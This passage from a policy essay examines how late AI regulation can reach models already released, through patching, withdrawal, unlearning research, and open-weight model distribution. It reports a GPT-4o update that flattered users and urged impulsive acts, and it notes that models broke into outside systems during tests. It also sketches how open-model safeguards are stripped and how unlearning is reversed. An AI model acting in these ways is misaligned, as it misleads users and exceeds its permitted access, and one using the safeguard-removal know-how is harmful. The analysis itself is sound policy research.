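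Voluntary work has also helped lawmakers. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. This is a real benefit of letting companies go first, because legislators writing detailed safety requirements in 2022 would have had little experience to draw on. The laws now influence what companies write, too. OpenAI has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU code, and Anthropic handles its legal duties in documents separate from its own policy. Companies can still rewrite their own policies whenever they like, but doing so does not remove their legal duties.

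### Which changes a delay could have caused

The dates do not support the idea that the EU's postponement led companies to weaken their promises. OpenAI published its clause in April 2025, seven months before the Commission proposed the postponement, and Anthropic changed its policy while lawmakers were still negotiating.

The postponed rules also concern uses such as hiring and credit, not the dangers that the two company policies address, such as biological weapons. Even if every hiring tool in Europe had met the high-risk requirements in August 2026, Anthropic would have been no more confident that its rivals would pause.

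The laws that do cover those dangers, SB 53 and the EU's safety duties for the most advanced models, were not delayed. Neither requires every leading developer to reach a particular level of safety before going further, which is the kind of rule Anthropic complained was missing. No legislature had passed such a rule, so there was none to postpone.

Companies can be in the same position whether a legislature has postponed rules or not yet passed any. Each company has to guess what the others will do, and Anthropic's account suggests that as competition grows, companies may not keep promises they made in a calmer period. The account is self-serving, since a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise would rather blame its rivals. But it agrees with what OpenAI wrote in its clause ten months earlier, when OpenAI was changing a different policy for its own reasons.

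Competition would continue under a binding rule. Eight of the thirteen record-setting models came out after the EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun. But a common minimum standard could limit how companies compete. OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so a rule that forbade such releases would give OpenAI fewer occasions to use it. A rival not covered by the rule could still release such a system and trigger the clause.

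For hiring tools, the cause of any rush would be easier to identify. Vendors compete for customers whatever the law requires, but only the exemption gives them a reason to launch before a particular date. If launches cluster before December 2027, and only among tools on the high-risk list, the cut-off is the likely cause. If vendors test less carefully throughout, competition is the better explanation. In that case, starting the rules earlier would have helped only if they required better testing.

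### Companies that ask for a rule

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wanted the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the development of AI by AI. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. By then several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

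Amodei proposed legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Leading developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a training run it considered too dangerous. A developer with a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not support a general pause.

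That wait would be long by current standards. OpenAI set four records in a row on Epoch AI's index between December 2025 and April 2026, at intervals of 56, 28 and 49 days, all shorter than the minimum wait. But those intervals are between release dates, and the wait would presumably begin earlier, when a model was ready for research inside the company. It would also apply only to a "much stronger" model, and perhaps none of the four qualified. A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, and the AI Act has the same difficulty with a series of minor updates.

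Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. There are decent grounds for the suspicion. A large company can pay for risk assessments and outside tests far more easily than a new competitor can, and the companies that already run such tests would strongly influence the official version. Making every leading developer wait would also preserve the current leader's advantage.

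Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as an attempt only to burden small competitors. The plan would make developers with the strongest models wait, and would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. In its February policy, Anthropic had also recommended that third parties decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate, and had suggested sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs.

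A company can race while asking for a rule against racing without contradicting itself. In the simplest race models, each competitor does better if everyone is bound, but still cuts corners if nobody is. A chief executive who calls for such a rule could therefore be sincere or cynical. It will be easier to tell which when Congress is considering a specific text and companies have to decide whether to support the clauses that would cost them money.

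Companies could carry out some of the plan without Congress. Any company could now give outside evaluators a desk and access to its unreleased models, and its competitors would gain very little. But if only one company waited 90 days between models, it would fall behind, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause.

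## Correcting or withdrawing a model that its developer still hosts

A late rule can still affect a hosted model because the developer can patch or withdraw it, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes. How much the rule can achieve depends on whether it concerns what the model does now or how the developer built it.

### From filters to withdrawal

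The quickest changes leave the model itself unchanged. A developer can add a filter that blocks certain requests or answers, which could satisfy a rule against particular content, such as China's requirement to stop generating illegal material. But a filter works only if an individual request or answer looks wrong. It would miss the bias in a hiring tool that ranks women too low, because each list looks normal and the bias shows up only across hundreds of them.

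Access limits suit duties that depend on who is using the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two access levels for approved cybersecurity defenders, introduced in August 2026. A developer can also send some conversations to a different model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed doing this in September 2025 when a chat turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had picked.

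System instructions are text that the developer adds to every conversation, telling the model how to behave. They could tell a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, or to refer people in distress to a helpline. Models do not always follow their instructions, so a regulator would need to see test results as well as the instructions themselves.

If an update introduced a fault, the developer can restore the previous version, which took OpenAI about a day in the case described below. Restoring it would satisfy an order to undo a harmful change, but would not help if the previous version has the same fault or if a new law sets a standard that no earlier version met.

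Further training changes the model itself, so it is the natural way to meet duties on accuracy, bias or resistance to misuse. It takes longer, though perhaps not very long. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, about one every ten weeks. At that pace, the three months that China's draft rules gave providers for retraining seems feasible, at least for faults that training can fix.

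Withdrawal ends any duty to operate the model safely, because nobody is operating it any more. A developer can do this very quickly but usually prefers not to. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of past and planned closures, the company gives at least six months' notice for its main models unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. That exception matters, because it means OpenAI's notice policy would not stand in the way of an urgent order from a regulator. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users of its Codex programming models just three days' notice. (One of them appears again on a list of models due to close the following January, so the first closure seems to have been incomplete.)

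### Duties about how a model was made

All of these measures affect future behaviour, but they cannot produce a record of where the training data came from if nobody kept one. A developer can replace some missing documents by testing the finished model for bias or accuracy and writing up the results, but it may not be able to reconstruct a list of the books and websites used in 2023. It would then have to disclose the gap, which the European Commission will accept in some cases, or train a new model on data it can account for.

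A rule may also object to the data itself, for example because it includes private medical records. Deleting the records from the company's storage does not change the model, since training has already adjusted the weights in response to them. (Some regulators have ordered companies to delete the models too.)

*Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data without training again from the beginning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term only for methods that aim to match a model retrained without that data. Suppose *U* stands for the models that an unlearning procedure might produce, and *R* for the models that retraining might produce. (Each is a range of possible models, because training involves chance.) Unlearning succeeds if

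distance(*U*, *R*) ≤ τ

where τ is the largest difference that the person asking for deletion is willing to tolerate.

Removing the influence of training data is a much stricter requirement than making a model refuse to discuss something. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a developer trains a model on worked mathematics solutions that it had no right to use, then stops the model from answering the same questions. The model may still be better at mathematics because of those solutions, and the developer was supposed to remove that improvement too. The model should keep only the skill that a model retrained without the solutions would also have.

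### What the unlearning experiments found

The simplest unlearning method, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make a text less likely instead of more likely. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that this method cannot reliably match retraining, at least for simple linear models trained in stages.

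The argument compares two models that differ slightly because they learned the same data in different orders. Each step of gradient ascent multiplies part of that difference. If the factor were 1.1, that part would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Both models are supposed to end up close to the same retrained model, which is impossible if they are far from each other.

Yu and colleagues saw a similar divergence in language models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. After unlearning, the loss of accuracy on a school mathematics test varied by over 20 per cent depending on the order of training. Their result does not apply to methods that also use the data the model is meant to keep, or to training runs designed with deletion in mind.

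Another way to check whether a model has lost knowledge is to see how quickly it relearns it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After a standard unlearning method, the model needed 13 million tokens (pieces of text) of biology to return to the normal level. A model that had never seen the biology articles, or articles on neighbouring subjects, needed 92 million, so the unlearned model had evidently kept a lot of its biology knowledge.

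Larger models relearn quickly too. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) used gradient ascent to lower one model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 64.8 to 38.9 per cent. After that, 25 steps of further training on just 100 examples raised the score to 61.0 per cent, reversing 85 per cent of the drop. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but the model still reached 58.4 per cent after 100 steps.

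*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports somewhat better results. Its method kept accuracy on a set of forgotten facts at 3 per cent after further training on other data. A harder test retrained the model on some of the forgotten topics, and accuracy on the remaining ones rose only to 15 per cent after 1,000 steps. The two results need not conflict, because forgetting a set of facts may be easier than forgetting a field of science.

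Relearning is a smaller danger for a hosted model than these figures suggest, because outsiders cannot train it unless the developer lets them. OpenAI is ending that access on its self-service platform for other reasons, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs there. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that nearly all the removed knowledge came back within 200 training steps, but that a developer in control of the weights could apply the unlearning again with little compute. Unlearning could therefore help a hosting developer meet a duty to reduce risk, but it is much less convincing as a way to meet a duty to delete data.

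A developer may also have to prove that it deleted data. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) tested eleven unlearning methods on whether the model forgot the data, whether it kept its other abilities, whether outsiders could tell what it had forgotten, and whether the developer had evidence of the deletion. No method passed all four tests, and ten of the eleven damaged the model's other abilities too much. The paper's proposed fix improves most of the scores, but it uses the original model to draft each answer and rejects drafts that contain the forgotten material. The original model would therefore stay in service with the user's data still in its weights, and a user who asked for deletion might reasonably object.

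Exact deletion is possible if the developer prepares for it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a method that records every step of a training run, then returns to a copy saved before the unwanted data first appeared and repeats the rest without it. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, every number matched a separate run without that data. The method saves little computation when the unwanted examples are scattered. With nine examples placed at random, the first comes on average a tenth of the way through, so the developer has to repeat about 90 per cent of the run.

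It also cannot help with a model whose developer kept no such records. Shilov and colleagues have a different method, which confines risky knowledge to a removable part of the model and makes relearning about as slow as if the model had never seen the data, but that too has to be in place during training. If a rule requiring such preparation were delayed, these methods could never be used on models trained without that preparation in the meantime, even if their developers hosted them and wanted to comply.

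### The flattering update of April 2025

The best-documented correction of a hosted model was complete about five days after the faulty update's release began. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, confirm their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

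The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests, and a small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users' reactions were positive. OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to the flattery, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one.

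So a developer can withdraw a faulty version from a very large number of people within a day. But this case was easy because OpenAI agreed that the update was faulty, wanted to fix it, and had an acceptable earlier version to restore. The update was also only a few days old, so people had had little time to become dependent on it.

### GPT-4o's users resist its retirement

Withdrawing the whole model was harder. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after the first attempt.

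*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13 per cent described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Lai also found that people who felt OpenAI had taken away their choice were more likely to protest in terms of rights. The posts were all in English and came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, so the study can identify kinds of dependence but can't measure how common each is.

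By January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026), though that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. OpenAI had used the intervening months to make GPT-5's successors warmer and easier to customise, partly in response to the complaints. The delay may have made the withdrawal less painful, but it also kept people using a model that OpenAI had some concerns about. Wu notes that when OpenAI discussed ChatGPT's safety, it had listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

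VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. The argument is unfair to those who used the model mainly for work, but it suggests that a regulator would find withdrawal hardest where the harm is dependence, since the people most affected would be the most opposed. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) concludes that regulators have to act before such attachment becomes widespread. This is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma, with attachment rather than investment making late intervention difficult.

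### How long hosted models last

After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, other companies could still build on it through OpenAI's API. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two main versions there on 14 January 2027, 32 months after the model's release. Similarly, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT after about four months but will stay in the API for almost seventeen.

OpenAI and Anthropic put dates in the names of many models and publish their closing dates, so readers can estimate how long a model lasts. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists eleven such models that the company retired between July 2025 and November 2026. They lasted 12 to 25 months, with a median of 14. Twenty general-purpose OpenAI models and versions with closing dates from October 2026 to April 2027 last 12 to 30 months, with a median of about 19.

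| Model | Date in its name | Leaves the developer's API | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, second version | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |

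GPT-4 is not among the twenty because its name gives no year. Lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but leaving out recent models that have no closing date yet makes the drop look larger than it is.

Some models also remain available after their official retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated computing capacity to keep using a retired model. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude on services they run themselves, and they set their own retirement dates.

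### Does the exemption run out by itself?

For general-purpose models, it nearly does. The AI Act gives models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, and most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's will be gone by then. Anthropic has already closed every model on its list with an earlier date, although Claude Opus 3 would have to comply if it were still on offer. (A newer version built on the same original training run still counts as the old model, so a few may turn out to be older than their names suggest.)

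The high-risk rules work differently because their exemption applies to the hiring tool, not to the model inside it. A vendor may have to replace that model when its developer withdraws it. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the office automation company Make, warned customers that anything they had built on Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they switched to another model. Switching the model in a hiring tool may or may not end the tool's exemption.

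Suppose the vendor first sells its tool in November 2027, using a hosted model released that month. If the model lasts 14 to 19 months, the vendor must replace it between January and June 2029. On a strict reading of the Act, the replacement would end the tool's exemption 13 to 18 months after the high-risk rules start. If authorities treat each replacement as ordinary maintenance, the tool could go through five models in eight years and remain exempt.

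A vendor can also avoid the question by running its own copy of an open-weight model, which the developer cannot retire. The exemption gives the vendor some reason to do this and to leave the copy unchanged. A tool might then keep using its 2027 model when it would otherwise have received a better one every year or two.

Medical products are even less likely to lose their exemption this way. Suppose a private clinic buys a scan-reading device with a built-in model in July 2028, just before the rules for such products begin. The clinic may use it for ten years. The device's maker also has to satisfy medical-device law before making a significant change, which is a good reason to keep the model it has already tested. By 2038, developers of hosted models could have replaced theirs half a dozen times without affecting the device.

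The AI Office could remove some of the doubt about hiring tools by stating in its guidelines whether replacing a tool's underlying model counts as a substantial modification. If it does, more tools will come under the Act as developers retire the hosted models they run on, but vendors will have a stronger reason to avoid hosted models. A fixed deadline for all old tools would not give vendors that reason, because a tool would come under the Act even if it kept its old model.

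## Applying later rules to models whose weights are public

OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because it held the only copies. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model it released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues reported in 2026 that people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. (That counts downloads, not people. An automated system may fetch the same files over and over, and the figure misses copies that people pass on in other ways.)

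A model's weights are a large file, and anyone who has it can store it, run it offline or upload it to another site. If the developer deletes the original page, new users have to look elsewhere, but existing copies keep working. A determined person needs only one surviving copy, but Bengio and colleagues think removal from the big sites is still a significant barrier to many casual misusers.

Users can also alter the model. A filter supplied with the weights is a separate program, so a user can leave it out. Removing the refusals that a developer has trained into the weights takes more skill, but only one team has to do it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this team can upload the altered model for everyone else. (Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the developer of the open-weight GLM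 models.) Casper and colleagues report that people have deliberately disabled the safeguards of thousands of open text models. Further training on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's safety training by accident.

The developer cannot read the requests that people make on their own computers or ban those who misuse the model. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but every company that built on the old one has to notice and install it.

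When a model's weights are public, the share of copies that a later rule cannot reach for technical reasons can be large from the day of release, and the rule has to work through whoever holds the copies.

### How far open models trail closed ones

This matters more as open models become more capable. They are only months behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. Epoch AI put the average lag in the first part of 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

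The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. On the short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as a closed model four months older, and on the networks it matched one almost seven months older. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The table adds earlier and later measurements from AISI and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

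| Measurement | Open models | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, October 2025 | Average | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, hacking, 2025 | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
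| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The gap between open and closed models shows no clear trend. AISI saw the gap in hacking ability shrink, while Epoch AI's general measure has barely changed. A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved suddenly. In April 2026, AISI observed some of its largest recorded jumps in two closed models, and warned that its figures do not predict when open models will catch up. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a later Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks.

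The lag between closed and open models sets a deadline for rules about releases. Suppose a closed model is the first to show a dangerous ability, and an open model will match it four months later. A rule that takes effect within those four months can require the open model's developer to test for the ability, add safeguards or withhold the weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can download and keep a model with that ability.

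If lawmakers postpone such a rule by sixteen months and open models trail closed ones by four months, any ability that closed models gain in the first twelve months of the delay will be available in open models before the rule applies. With a seven-month lag, this holds for abilities gained in the first nine months. The calculation assumes that somebody trains a matching model and publishes it, which may not happen. The EU's own sixteen-month delay did not affect its duties for general-purpose models.

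The abilities of open models become easier to use over time. The largest open models need expensive hardware, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less earlier. The cost of a given level of performance is also falling quickly.

Security fixes for the Firefox web browser become public before users receive them. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Nobody can withdraw the model, so the best remedy may well be for Firefox's developers to deliver fixes sooner.

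### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, shows what happens when a developer tries to withdraw a popular open model. Runway created it, and Stability AI paid for the computing power. In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train this model and many others. David Thiel, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2023), said that legitimate platforms could stop offering the older versions for download.

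LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later. But cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face until Runway removed it in late August 2024. People downloaded it over 6 million times in a single month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

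Accounts of why the model was removed differ. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. The IEEE Spectrum writers had just been asking Runway and Hugging Face why the model was still available, and they believed their questions had prompted the decision. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down. Neither account mentions an order from a regulator, so the case shows what removal can achieve but not what a legal order would have added.

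Removing Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face did little to limit access to it. Civitai, another site for sharing models, continued to offer it and hundreds of models derived from it. The model also returned to Hugging Face. Comfy-Org's archive page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, has a file identical to Runway's original, which Comfy-Org says it keeps for purposes such as testing old models. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* appears on another copy, with a notice that the page mirrors the deprecated one. People have since made new versions from a mirror, so the model no longer depends on Runway's page.

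The removal may still have put off some casual users. Nobody can check this properly, because the archive page does not track downloads and no site can count private copies. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse imagery.

Stability AI withdrew two later versions, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, partly because of the AI Act. It told users that it was consolidating its models and preparing for the Act's 2026 requirements. When a user in the forum discussion *Stable Diffusion 2.1* asked whether anyone could bring that version back, the reply pointed to copies hosted elsewhere.

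A developer can avoid the August 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models by retiring a model early. If the model's weights are public, though, other people can keep distributing the same file. Someone who uploads an unchanged copy did not develop the model and presumably does not take on the developer's duties, so the model would remain available with no company responsible for its documentation.

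### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Developers could at least improve the documents that accompany an open model, since that does not require changing any copies. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, published November 2026) looked for signs of this among the public models, datasets and demonstration apps created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. The study searched about 4.2 million description pages, a million discussions and more than 70 million commits (recorded changes to files) for the Act's name, abbreviation or number.

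Two people then independently read and classified all 3,332 matches, agreeing 96 per cent of the time before they settled their differences. They discarded more than half as irrelevant or not in English. Most of the false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language.

That left 1,394 description pages, 41 discussions and 132 commits. About one model description page in 2,000 mentioned the Act. Of those 1,012 pages, 955 contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners said they complied and others said compliance was up to the user, but few explained how anyone had complied. One owner claimed that a model fell below the Act's computing threshold for general-purpose models, but that threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, not the Act.

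Users do not seem to be policing the site either. They alleged a breach of the Act in fifteen discussions, but one person started ten of these, and other users reported some of those ten as spam.

These numbers overstate the problem. Most people who upload a model have changed someone else's too little to count as its provider under the Commission's guidelines. A provider of a free and open-source general-purpose model needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, unless the model poses systemic risk. The search would also miss a developer who published both documents without naming the Act.

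Mojica-Hanke and colleagues examined the description pages at one point in time and did not compare old models with new ones, so their study cannot show whether the documentation of older models changed. Only 40 relevant commits to model pages mentioned the Act, too few to suggest widespread updates, but the deadline for older models is still to come. A better test would be to save the older models' pages now, check them again after the deadline, and look for the required documents instead of the law's name.

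### What a later rule can still govern

Lawmakers can regulate the people and companies that distribute or use a model whose weights are public, but they cannot recall the model itself. How well such regulation works depends on the harm they want to prevent.

A rule can require sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model or check who downloads it. Sites can easily recognise an exact copy by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's, but changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so they would need other ways to identify altered versions. Researchers have methods for tracing a model's ancestry and for hiding a watermark in its weights, but Tse and colleagues say people can defeat both with some effort. They also note that restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

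Laws could also target cloud companies, because running the largest open models takes more computing power than most people own. A law could require these companies to verify their customers or to stop hosting a particular model. This works best soon after a model comes out, because users no longer need a cloud company once a smaller model can do the same things on a home computer.

Companies that build products on open models are much easier to regulate. If a vendor runs its hiring tool on a downloaded model, the vendor has the copy and can retrain or replace it, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply even to tools built on open models. The vendor may have to fix the model without the original developer's help, but it is a known company with customers and a business to lose. Later rules can therefore still address harms that come mainly from commercial products, even when the weights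 are public.

Private misuse is harder to stop. Breaking into a computer is a crime whatever software the attacker uses, and lawmakers can extend criminal law to new kinds of misuse. But the police have to find the offender, usually after the harm has happened. Developers can also forbid certain uses in a licence, but a licence is a weaker safeguard than criminal law. Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, yet Chinese researchers allegedly used the models for military purposes anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

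A rule can also govern the next release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, citing the model's potential for misuse. Selected security partners tested it first. The company then widened access and offered the model through an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A law could require every developer of a highly capable open model to follow those steps. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice already concentrates on safeguards before release because open models are so difficult to monitor afterwards.

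Such a rule protects people only if the new model can do something dangerous that older public models cannot. Most users will move to the new model because it is better, but someone who wants a model without safeguards has less reason to switch.

### Safeguards built in before release

The most promising safeguard for open models is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model does not learn it. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Casper and colleagues describe one filter that used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

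In experiments, filtering training data has greatly reduced what models know about hazardous biology, and filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection. Filtering has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for habits such as using offensive language. One version had little effect on gpt-oss. Filtering is also awkward for cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it.

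Safeguards that developers add after training tend to be fragile. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that retraining on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which ten unrelated examples were enough. A developer that confines risky knowledge to a removable part of the model could leave that part out of the public version, but researchers have demonstrated this only on a small scale.

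The leading open models do not seem to have strong protection yet. AISI said safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison.

If a rule requiring filtering were delayed, unfiltered open models released in the meantime would therefore remain available after it took effect. The developer of a hosted model could still switch all users to a filtered replacement. The value of an early rule depends on whether filtering works against the danger in question, which is not yet certain for hacking.

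### Benefits and the argument from small added risk

The lack of central control also makes open models useful. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' data to another company. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety research requires, and developers can adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect. Security teams can use open models to search for weaknesses in their own systems.

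Open models are also often cheaper. One of AISI's long hacking tests cost about $85 with the closed models AISI compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers benefit from low prices as much as anyone else. An open model also gives users a stable base that no provider can change or retire. People who lost access to GPT-4o would have valued that stability, though a regulator might see it as the problem.

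The total value of these benefits is hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of advanced open models, so they relied on estimates for open-source software and open science. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, though they do not treat this as proof of safety.

Supporters of open release argue that regulators should look at *marginal risk*, the harm a new model adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. If several public models can already answer a dangerous question, one more may change very little. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes the tests OpenAI carried out before releasing gpt-oss-120b. On one test of practical biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed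 model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed comparably, so withholding gpt-oss-120b would have kept little of that particular ability from the public. (OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.)

This is a good argument against singling out one model that resembles many others. It works less well when the comparison is with a closed model, whose developer can monitor users and block requests. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the total risk would rise by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no single increase looked alarming.

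Delay also affects how regulators assess marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to what people can already do. Every open model released in the interim becomes part of that baseline, so the next one appears to add less risk. A regulator that starts in 2028 and considers only marginal risk might approve a model it would have rejected in 2026, because similar models had since become public. That could be the right decision in 2028, since blocking the new model would no longer prevent much harm. To prevent that harm, the regulator would have had to act before the first of those similar models came out.

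## Cases in which authorities acted against AI systems already in use

Authorities acting against AI systems already in use have mostly relied on laws older than those systems. The first large case began in Italy four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016. The GDPR imposes a continuing duty on anyone who handles personal data, so it applied regardless of when ChatGPT was released.

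OpenAI blocked users in Italy from ChatGPT in 2023 after an order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The Garante set conditions for lifting the order on 11 April, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. By then it had expanded its privacy notices, asked Italian users to confirm their age, and given people a way to object to the use of their data for training.

The model itself stayed the same. OpenAI told the Garante that it could erase false information about a person on request but that correcting it was technically impossible at the time. It also remained unclear whether OpenAI's original training on personal data had a legal basis.

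Some people bypassed Italy's block on ChatGPT while it was in force. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose.

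The Garante kept investigating, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the Garante alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models, had not reported the March 2023 breach, and had no system for verifying users' ages.

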